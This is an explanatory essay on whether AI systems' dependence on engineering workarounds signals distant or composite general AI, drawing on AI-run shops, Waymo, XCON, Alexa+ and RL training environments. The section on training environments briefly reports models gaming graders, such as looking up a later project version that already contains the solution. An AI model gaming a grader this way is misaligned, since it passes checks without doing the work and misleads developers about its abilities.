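# Does AI's reliance on engineering tricks mean general AI is further off, or that general AI will be built from such tricks?

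## What are engineering tricks, and what are they taken to show?

An engineering trick is a fix that people design and add because an AI system does not handle some case by itself. It may be a line of instructions or a whole team of people on call. Most AI systems in commercial use work partly because of such tricks. General AI would be able to learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and forecasters who try to predict when it will arrive disagree about what the need for these tricks shows.

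Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a small example. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems for safety, leased the premises and put an AI agent named Luna in charge, with $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no contractual step. It "needed a nudge from us", Andon Labs wrote in a passage that Pirate Wires quoted. In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna recommended dismissal only after the company's staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess the worker again. People at the company then reviewed the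 recommendation and carried it out.

The trick here is the nudge. On the "further off" reading, it stands in for an ability that the system lacks, since a human manager who had written a rule would seldom need an outsider to point out that it existed. General AI is still some way away as long as people must supply such abilities case by case. On the "made of tricks" reading, the nudge is an unfinished component. Someone will turn it into an automatic reminder, other people will close thousands of similar gaps, and general AI will consist of the accumulated fixes or at least depend on them.

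The podcast host Robert Wiblin counts the gap between clean tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. He considers AI-run shops and cafés some of the best available attempts to measure that gap.

### Why a model loses track of its own rules

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers normally leave the weights fixed once training ends, so a mistake the model makes on Tuesday doesn't change how it behaves on Wednesday unless something outside the model carries the information across. A model with fixed weights therefore lacks continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after deployment without a new training run.

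The model does have a context window, which is the text it can work from at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that people or software have placed there. Text outside the window has no effect on the output. Andon Labs put an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of ordering and staff at a café in Stockholm. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected the limited context window, because the agent had no record of old orders once they had left it. Luna's trouble looks similar. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), summarising an article in *Time*, attributes the delay to a staff handbook that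 had "disappeared" from working memory.

Developers can still change the weights by training the model further. In reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training environment is a simulated task together with its scoring program. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a finished model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and checks. Luna is a general-purpose model inside a shopkeeping harness.

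### Where the tricks sit

Designers apply some tricks before anyone uses the model. They adjust the network's architecture, for instance so that it can handle longer texts. They also choose the training data and build environments for the model to practise in. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers aimed at precise capabilities. Patel also describes a supply chain of companies that make environments in which a model practises using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.

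Tricks of this sort are hard to count because after training they are no longer separate parts of the system. An outsider who sees a model use a spreadsheet well cannot tell whether it generalised from other software or was trained at length on that program. A system may appear to be free of tricks only because its developers moved them into training.

Tricks in the harness are easier to see. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small office shop under the name Claudius. The first phase lost money. For the second, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, they gave Claudius a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, a tool for setting itself reminders and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. They also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product.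 The quoted prices and waits increased but became more realistic, and Anthropic ranked this requirement among its most effective changes.

A second agent, added as a checker and given the role of the shop's chief executive, did less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Over the second phase, the shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. It is unclear how much the tricks contributed to this, because Anthropic moved Claudius to newer and more capable models at the same time.

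Memory files, probably the most common trick in agents, can fail in a way that calls for another trick. The programmer Christopher Meiklejohn uses a version of Claude that writes lessons to disk and reads them back at the start of each conversation. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports that the notes piled up while the behaviour stayed the same, and that one bug happened five times. This is one programmer's experience, but it matches what happened at Andon Market, where the system also had the policy in storage and did not act on it until someone told it to look.

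People can also adapt the world to the system. Operators of driverless taxis prepare detailed maps, keep the cars to approved areas and employ staff who can help remotely. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described several such measures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Six times in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then recalled the driving system on 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher against other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Outside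 the car, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and expanded remote assistance.

Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, but the repair failed. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Three cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, without a collision or an injury, and in another incident a car had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Ten days after the ban took effect, Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported a further recall. Like Waymo's own restrictions in spring, but on a larger scale, the ban keeps the system away from the difficult case without making it any better at handling construction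 zones.

### Which tricks count as evidence

How widely a trick applies matters more to the dispute than where it sits. A task-specific trick holds human knowledge of one task and does not transfer to others. Waymo's rule about slowing down near roadworks, for example, does not help with running a shop. A general-purpose trick, such as letting a model keep notes or run code, helps across many tasks. The distinction is not sharp, because practice with a single tool such as a web browser can help with many jobs. Even Patel, who thinks that training skills in one by one cannot automate whole jobs, accepts that such training makes sense for common tools.

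Most of the support for the "further off" reading comes from task-specific tricks, because each one fills a single gap and leaves the next one open. General-purpose tricks support it less, since people also keep notebooks and follow checklists, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Anthropic made this comparison when it likened the procedure it had forced on Claudius to bureaucracy, which gives human organisations a kind of institutional memory. The comparison is limited, though, because people usually know when to consult their notebooks.

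Tricks can also be temporary, making up for a weakness that later systems will not have, or lasting, staying useful however capable the system becomes. A rough test for a lasting trick is whether an employer would give the same help to a capable new employee. Telling Luna that it had an attendance policy fails this test, but the customer database and the record of what stock cost pass easily. So does human approval of purchases, which Anthropic kept in place throughout and which many firms require of their employees.

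Some tricks last for reasons that have little to do with an AI's ability. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at Andon Market, on guaranteed pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A better model would not by itself remove the reason for that arrangement.

A trick that helps with many tasks won't necessarily outlast one built for a single task. Continual learning might make much of a notes file unnecessary, for example, even though the file helps with almost any task. A list of closed motorway ramps serves one narrow purpose but could remain useful as long as crews repair roads.

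### Two definitions of general AI

How much reliance on tricks counts against a system depends on what general AI means. Patel defines it as AI that can completely automate about 95% of knowledge work jobs. Under this definition, how the system is built doesn't matter, so a system made of a million separately trained skills would qualify if it did the work of accountants, lawyers and analysts.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzle benchmarks, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Under that definition, a task-specific trick doesn't count as intelligence, because it is knowledge that the designers put in. Engineers can make a system highly skilled at almost any single task with enough hand-written rules or training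 data, but that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a new task.

A system can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. A large collection of trained-in skills might satisfy Patel's standard but not Chollet's. A system that learned any unfamiliar game within minutes would do well by Chollet's measure before it had taken over a single job. In practice the standards may overlap more than this suggests, because jobs keep presenting situations nobody prepared for, and a system that learns slowly will need a person to step in each time.

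Another difficulty with Patel's standard is that nobody knows in advance which abilities it requires. He admits that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, and he concluded that there was more to both intelligence and labour than he had realised. Forecasting general AI in his sense therefore partly involves estimating how many such surprises remain.

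### When it comes and what it is made of

The "further off" reading is about when general AI will arrive, while the "made of tricks" reading is about what it will consist of. Both can be true if the tricks of 2026 show that important abilities are missing, and those abilities arrive years later as a long series of further tricks.

Arguments about what intelligence is made of are older than today's language models. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects them, ties the question to lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. It compares a picture of intelligence as a single technology, like a car, in which a team could specialise, with a picture of it as something like a city, where one word covers many separate technologies. Neither picture determines when general AI will arrive, because a simple core idea could be known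 for years before there was enough computing power to make it practical to run, and a system with many intricate parts could be one minor adjustment away from working.

If near means within a few years and far means a decade or more, there are four combinations:

- Near and simple: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits progress mainly to scaling up a few general ingredients, and wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026.
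- Near and composite: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called AI able to do an AI researcher's job plausible by 2027 and expected part of the gain to come from tools and scaffolding added to larger models.
- Far and simple: Patel thinks that one ability above all is missing, human-like learning on the job, and expects general AI "in the next decade or two".
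- Far and composite: the economist Robin Hanson, who sees innovation as mostly an accumulation of small gains, estimated in *The Age of Em* (2016) that human-level software would take centuries at past rates of progress.

These labels oversimplify people's views. The subtitle of Patel's essay describes him as only "moderately bearish" in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He also expects continual learning, the ability he says is missing, to improve gradually rather than arrive as a single invention, with human-level performance perhaps five to ten years away. He predicts that in 2030 he will be naming still more things that general AI needs. These expectations bring him somewhat closer to the composite side.

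Patel disagrees with the "made of tricks" reading about what will happen to the tricks. He argues that if models soon learn on the job by themselves, training them in advance on one skill after another is pointless, and the stock of training environments loses most of its value. On the "made of tricks" reading, the finished system would still rely on much of that stock.

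## How do systems built from many hand-made parts fail?

A system made of a million separately trained skills would count as general AI under Patel's definition. But real jobs require many skills in a row, and a system that chains good parts together can still perform poorly.

### Compounding error

If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p* to the power *n*. A task with ten steps at 99% each succeeds about 90% of the time. A task with twenty steps at 95% each succeeds only about 36% of the time, and raising that to 90% would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

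| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The same formula also gives reason for optimism. The number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without error is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), or roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that gains that look small on single-question tests can therefore mean large gains on long tasks.

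This assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout and that errors are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the odds at any other. Real errors often come in clusters. In the extreme case, where all twenty steps succeed or fail together, a system that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes 95% of its tasks instead of 36%, and the other 5% fail at every step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law. It describes something closer to the clustered case, in which runs either go fine or derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what causes a derailment.

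Errors also differ in how much they matter. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that if a language model has some chance *e* of going wrong at each small piece of text, a text of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the risk is concentrated in a few of the pieces. It cites a finding that only about 9% of the pieces in natural text depend strongly on distant context. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 pieces would be correct 37% of the time if every piece carried that risk, and 91% if only 90 did.

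Checking and retrying change the result more than anything else. Suppose a checker catches nine in ten errors in the twenty-step task, never rejects good work, and allows one new attempt at each step it rejects. Each step then succeeds about 99.3% of the time and the whole task about 86%, up from 36%. The gain disappears if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Retrying may fix a slip but won't fill a gap in the model's knowledge, and a checker with the same gap won't catch the resulting error. Anthropic ran into this problem when it gave its shopkeeping agent a supervisor built on the same model.

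Adding parts to a system can reduce compounding error as well as cause it. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly over long puzzles even when every step is easy, and that models need the task split into parts to stay stable. But added parts can also introduce new failures. Agents on long jobs often compress their earlier text to save room, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that a compression method tuned to keep what the task needs may drop a safety rule that has not come up lately.

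Engineers call a hand-written rule brittle because it works reliably in the cases its designers foresaw but fails in some they didn't. These failures are rarely random, so running the rule again doesn't help, and somebody has to write another one.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in so many combinations that nearly every order was unique. Staff had to work out which parts were missing from an order and where each part would go in the cabinets. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary software and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built R1, later called XCON, an expert system that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. For example, if the program was placing a certain terminal interface and had found a free slot of the right type, one rule had it check for panel space.

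The first version, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, recalls guessing that it held half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, and special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list these situations in advance, but remembered them when they saw the program get an order wrong.

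In a formal trial, R1 made 12 easily fixed mistakes on 50 orders, and DEC's experts were impressed. Factories began using it in January 1980, and people expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But between May and December, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some reports were mistaken and others came from bad input, but by McDermott's breakdown, roughly a quarter of all orders exposed a real fault in the rules or the parts data. The trial had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

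R1 gained more rules to meet new demands than to fix mistakes. A rewrite in 1980 had cut it to about 500 rules by removing redundancy and finding generalisations. By December it was back to about 850, and only about 100 of the added rules filled gaps revealed by problem reports. The rest gave it new abilities, such as planning the floor layout of a customer's computer room. In one case, factory staff complained that R1 completed every incomplete order, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. They wanted to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest.

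XCON grew from about 2,000 rules in 1982 to 3,300 in November 1983, along with 5,500 component descriptions, according to Kube-Dojo's history of the project, *The Rule-Based Fortune*. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a later figure of 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

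DEC planned a support group of 12 people for R1, and its engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program. Stephen Polit of DEC wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. The benefits were also large. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, credits the program with handling 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saving about $25 million a year.

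XCON thus reached routine use across a large company with all its rules still in place, and those rules let it do a job that ordinary programs could not. But each new product line required more work, because a specialist had to turn the manual for a new machine into rules, whereas a human configurer could read the manual directly.

Other expert systems fared worse. Gill, who followed up early commercial systems in 1995, found that most had fallen out of use between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Systems were usually abandoned because companies lost the developers or struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, rather than because of technical or economic failure. This only partly weakens the claim that brittleness killed expert systems, because losing developers does far more harm to a program that needs constant revision.

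### Technical debt in machine learning

Systems that learn from data should need fewer hand-written rules, but they still need a great deal of other hand-made software. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to launch but expensive to keep running. Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's metaphor for the effect of a shortcut, which lets a team ship sooner but leaves it with extra maintenance, much as a borrower gets money now and pays interest later.

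Much of the difficulty comes from glue code, which carries data into and out of a general-purpose learning package. Sculley and colleagues suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% glue. These figures were illustrative, not measured, and plenty of ordinary business software also consists of code that moves data around. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that the learning component lacks some ability. It better illustrates how hard these systems are to change, since glue written around one package makes it harder to try another. Data preparation can also become unwieldy. Each new source of information adds another step of collecting, joining or sampling, until the team has what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle, in which errors are hard to find and every test has to run from end to end.

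The best-known principle in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model weighs its inputs against each other, so nobody can change one in isolation. Suppose a model forecasts ice-cream sales using a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. The model adapts to the error during training. When a technician fixes the thermometer, the forecasts get worse, even though every part of the system is at least as good as before.

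Stacking fixes on top of each other makes this worse. A team that has a model for one problem may need to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output, then a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. Each correction is fitted to the mistakes of the model before it, so improving the first model can make the whole system worse, and the team may reach a point where it can't improve any single part without doing so. The formula *pⁿ* doesn't capture this problem, because under it a better part always means a better system. Instructions written to work around one language model's weaknesses can cause the same problem when a new model replaces it.

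Old fixes can be dangerous even when nobody uses them. The paper gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system.

These problems did not keep machine learning out of wide use. Companies use such systems, including their glue code, to rank search results and choose advertisements. The shortcuts let them launch sooner but slowed later improvements. Sculley and colleagues accept that some technical debt is worth taking on, but when a data pipeline becomes too tangled, they recommend scrapping it and redesigning from scratch.

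### Self-driving cars

In the classic design, a self-driving car's software works in stages. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lasers into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software picks a path for the car. Engineers can test each stage separately, which is an advantage when lives are at stake. But each stage passes on only a summary, in a format people designed, and later stages cannot use anything the summary leaves out.

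A fatal crash in 2018 shows how a system built from many hand-made parts can fail. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, the system stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone.

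Self-driving car companies supplemented the pipeline with detailed maps, approved service areas and remote staff. The maps reduce how much the perception system has to detect, but they give the car the wrong lane positions when a road crew moves the lanes.

Remote help works well as long as the cars get stuck at different times. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a person, and the outage caused more of these requests at once than the remote help was sized for. A backlog formed, and stopped cars added to the congestion.

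Handling rare cases took far longer than the pioneers of self-driving cars expected. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within about five years. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

Part of the delay came from having to prove that the cars were safe. Road crashes in the United States kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of doing better, a company would need a record of about 250 million miles without a death, and after a major software change it is unclear how much of the old record still counts. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides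 in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in a million rides comes up about every three weeks. A growing fleet should therefore keep producing new failures, even if the cars are getting better.

Some developers concluded that the hand-designed stages were the obstacle. In end-to-end learning, one neural network turns sensor data into a driving path, and training adjusts the whole network together, so nobody has to specify what one stage passes to the next. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, took this approach, aiming to drive in unfamiliar cities without detailed maps. Tesla adopted it for city streets with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers widely in 2024, and said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In December 2025, Waymo described a large model that is also trained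 end to end but still produces an explicit list of objects and road features as an intermediate step, so that separate software can check the proposed path.

End-to-end learning removed many tricks from the car's driving software but fewer from the way the car is operated. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, it kept to a limited area and put an employee in the passenger seat. End-to-end learning also makes some errors harder to fix. An engineer can correct a single planning rule, but to correct a network the team has to find or simulate more examples, retrain it and check that nothing else got worse, much as Sculley and colleagues would predict.

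Waymo's service is the best test of how far a system full of workarounds can go. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). The twelve largest fleets listed there covered at least 3,850 square kilometres. In late October, Waymo set out to add about 650 square kilometres within a week, about a sixth of those fleets' September total (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

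New cities also seem to be getting easier for Waymo to add. In Dallas, it began carrying riders from a waiting list in February and opened to everyone six months later, in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (August 2026). San Diego and Tampa took six weeks, with the first public rides at the start of September and open access in mid-October, a date given in Waymo's *From the road* (October 2026). The supply of cars may explain some of the difference, but if each city needed its own large collection of fixes, Waymo could hardly expand this quickly.

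Waymo's experience with freeways supports the opposite conclusion. In August, its Dallas customers still could not ride on them, because Waymo had not yet begun fully driverless tests there. In California, the record month came before the state barred Waymo from freeways for repeatedly failing at construction zones. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can use a freeway in Dallas on the first day and seldom needs more training to handle construction zones.

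This case therefore partly supports both readings of engineering tricks. It supports the "further off" reading on timing, because impressive early driving led well-informed people to expect a public service years too soon, and fixing rare cases accounted for much of the delay. It supports the "made of tricks" reading on the outcome, because restrictions let Waymo offer a service before it had a car that could drive anywhere, although they also delayed wide coverage.

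How far the lesson applies to general AI depends on whether other work can be restricted in the same way. A taxi company can decline a freeway trip and still sell rides across town. A system meant to do 95% of knowledge work can decline fewer cases, and in an office it is often harder to tell in advance which ones it can decline.

### Voice assistants

Amazon's original Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands and filled in the details. "Set a timer for ten minutes" became the timer command with a duration of ten minutes, which ordinary software then carried out. Alexa could not hold much of a conversation this way, but it was dependable for anything on the list. A language model can handle almost any phrasing but is less dependable. To switch on a lamp, it has to choose the right tool and supply exactly the right details, and it may not do this the same way twice.

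In Alexa+, language models interpret each request and pass it to groups of tools and instructions for particular kinds of task, such as controlling a smart home or ordering food. Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa built on a language model in September 2023 but did not launch Alexa+ until February 2025. Apple also tried to combine two systems in Siri, one for the existing commands and one for the language model. It postponed the new Siri in March 2025, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, later told staff that the hybrid would not have reached the quality Apple wanted. Apple started again with a new design, which it was still preparing for release in August 2026.

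That month, *Alexa+ versagt im Test* (Bergmann, 2026) described a trial in which the technology journalist David Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, many of them from Amazon's own list of suggestions. Alexa+ handled simple chat and Uber bookings tolerably well. While ordering food, it got stuck in a loop and stopped accepting details Pogue had already given. It also quoted wrong amounts for orders. When he asked for a tradesman and gave the time as "ASAP", it replied with a joke about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal.

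Compounding error would produce much of this pattern. A food order needs a restaurant, several dishes, options, an address and a payment. An assistant that handles each of ten such details correctly 95% of the time completes 60% of orders. Compounding error doesn't explain why simple commands would fail more often. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg, who had used Alexa for years for lights, timers and shopping lists, complained that Amazon had spoiled the things that used to work. Here the more likely cause is the way the parts are connected, because a request that once went straight to a fixed command now goes through a model first. Even a small drop in reliability would be noticeable, since for someone who gives twenty commands a day, going from 99.9% to 98% success means a failure every two or three days instead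 of one every seven weeks.

Thalberg switched Alexa+ off after a week. But Thalberg and Pogue are only two users, and Pogue chose many of the more ambitious tasks Amazon advertises, so their experience doesn't give a general failure rate. Amazon still distributed the product widely. By October 2026 Alexa+ was free to all Prime members on Amazon's speakers and tablets, in the app and on the web, as Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. The older commands had made Alexa useful years before a language model could run a household, and they set the standard of reliability that Alexa+ had to meet.

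## Why would a need for tricks mean that general AI is further off?

According to the "further off" view, XCON and Waymo's cars both lack the human ability to learn new work without anyone rebuilding part of them. Patel applied this reasoning to language models in December 2025, when AI companies were spending heavily on training environments.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel argues from what AI companies buy to what they must expect of their models. In steps, the argument goes like this:

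1. AI companies pay large sums to train skills into their models one at a time.
2. A model that learned on the job as people do would pick up these skills itself, which would make the advance training pointless.
3. So either the companies are wasting their money, or such a learner is not close.
4. The companies know their own models, so waste is the less likely explanation.
5. General AI needs such a learner, because most jobs depend on skills that nobody can train in ahead of time.
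6. General AI is therefore not close.

Patel supports the claim about jobs with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and "we could easily train for that". Patel doesn't dispute this, but somebody would have to collect and label images prepared in that particular laboratory's way, train a model, check it, and then start again for the next small task. A new colleague would need an explanation and a few corrections. By his count, people do about a hundred things a day that call for this kind of local judgement, and the list changes from day to day.

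Written instructions are a poor substitute for such corrections. In an essay six months earlier, Patel (2025) compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after a mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong.

Patel's other main example is robotics. With very little practice, people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control. He concludes that the hardware is good enough and that robots mainly lack a human-like learning algorithm. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a person who picks up the controls has already spent decades handling objects. Some of the difference may come from that experience, which would not count as intelligence under Chollet's definition.

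Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compared the use of expert-written data to the era of expert systems. Experts once turned their thinking into code, he says, and now they supply worked examples for models to imitate. The effort this takes moved him "slightly towards longer AI timelines", because he took it to imply that the models still lacked the core of learning. Unlike XCON's rules, though, a model trained on examples may handle cases that no expert wrote down, but how often it does so has to be tested.

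### How companies build training environments, and what they pay

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, consulted 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel. A model working in the copy is told to create a table of revenue by region from a raw dataset, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. When a task has no single right answer, the grader may be another language model with a list of criteria.

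Training compares many attempts at the same task, often 64 or 128. If they all succeed or all fail, the model has no differences to learn from. Builders therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one researcher suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

The hardest part is making the grader reliable, because models find ways to score well without doing the work. On coding tasks, for example, a model may look up a later version of the project that already contains the solution. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to guard against this. Graders, much like XCON's rules, are therefore made by hand and need repeated repair.

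The cost of an environment depends on how closely it copies the real product. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000. The computing power used to train on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers that cheap ones waste money.

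| Item | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of an ordinary website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 | Mechanize |

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200–2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Demand seems to have kept growing. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer said one supplier's annualized revenue had doubled to $2 billion in about four months. The laboratories still spend much more on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing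 in 2026.

### Karpathy and Sutskever

Two prominent researchers reached similar conclusions that autumn without relying on what companies spend. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast titled "AGI is still a decade away". He said the remaining problems were "tractable" but "still difficult". They included continual learning, using a computer reliably, and working with images and sound as well as text.

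Karpathy also criticised reinforcement learning itself. When a model solves a long problem, training typically uses the single final score to reinforce every step, including the wrong turns. A person would review the solution to work out which steps had helped. If Karpathy is right, companies need so many practice tasks partly because the model learns so little from each attempt.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more optimistic in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thought that agents outside coding suffered more from missing context and trouble with particular tasks than from a lack of intelligence, and that much of this could be solved quickly if people put in the work. His view assumes that the number of necessary fixes is manageable.

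Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well in contests after 100 hours. Models get even more practice than the first student. Sutskever also suspected that researchers choose training environments with the benchmarks in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what models can do, and said a system that learned like a human was 5 to 20 years away.

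Sutskever's version of the argument is easier to test than Patel's because it is a direct claim about how models generalise. Patel infers the same weakness from company budgets, which can have other explanations.

### Why companies might pay even if a better learner were close

One such explanation is cost. A developer can train a skill such as using Excel into a model once and then copy the model, whereas people each have to learn it themselves. OpenAI, for example, bought hundreds of website replicas for its ChatGPT agent, according to SemiAnalysis, and it can use them again for later models. Three hundred replicas at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, which is very little for a product with so many users. Even a model that learned on the job as well as any human might come with such skills already trained in.

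Patel replies that people underrate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company, and the same cost calculation supports him here. A hundred practice tasks at $200 each cost $20,000. Millions of customers can share that cost when a model learns to use a browser, but only one laboratory benefits when it learns to read that laboratory's slides. The developer of a general model usually doesn't have the laboratory's data either, and the laboratory may change its methods before the next model comes out.

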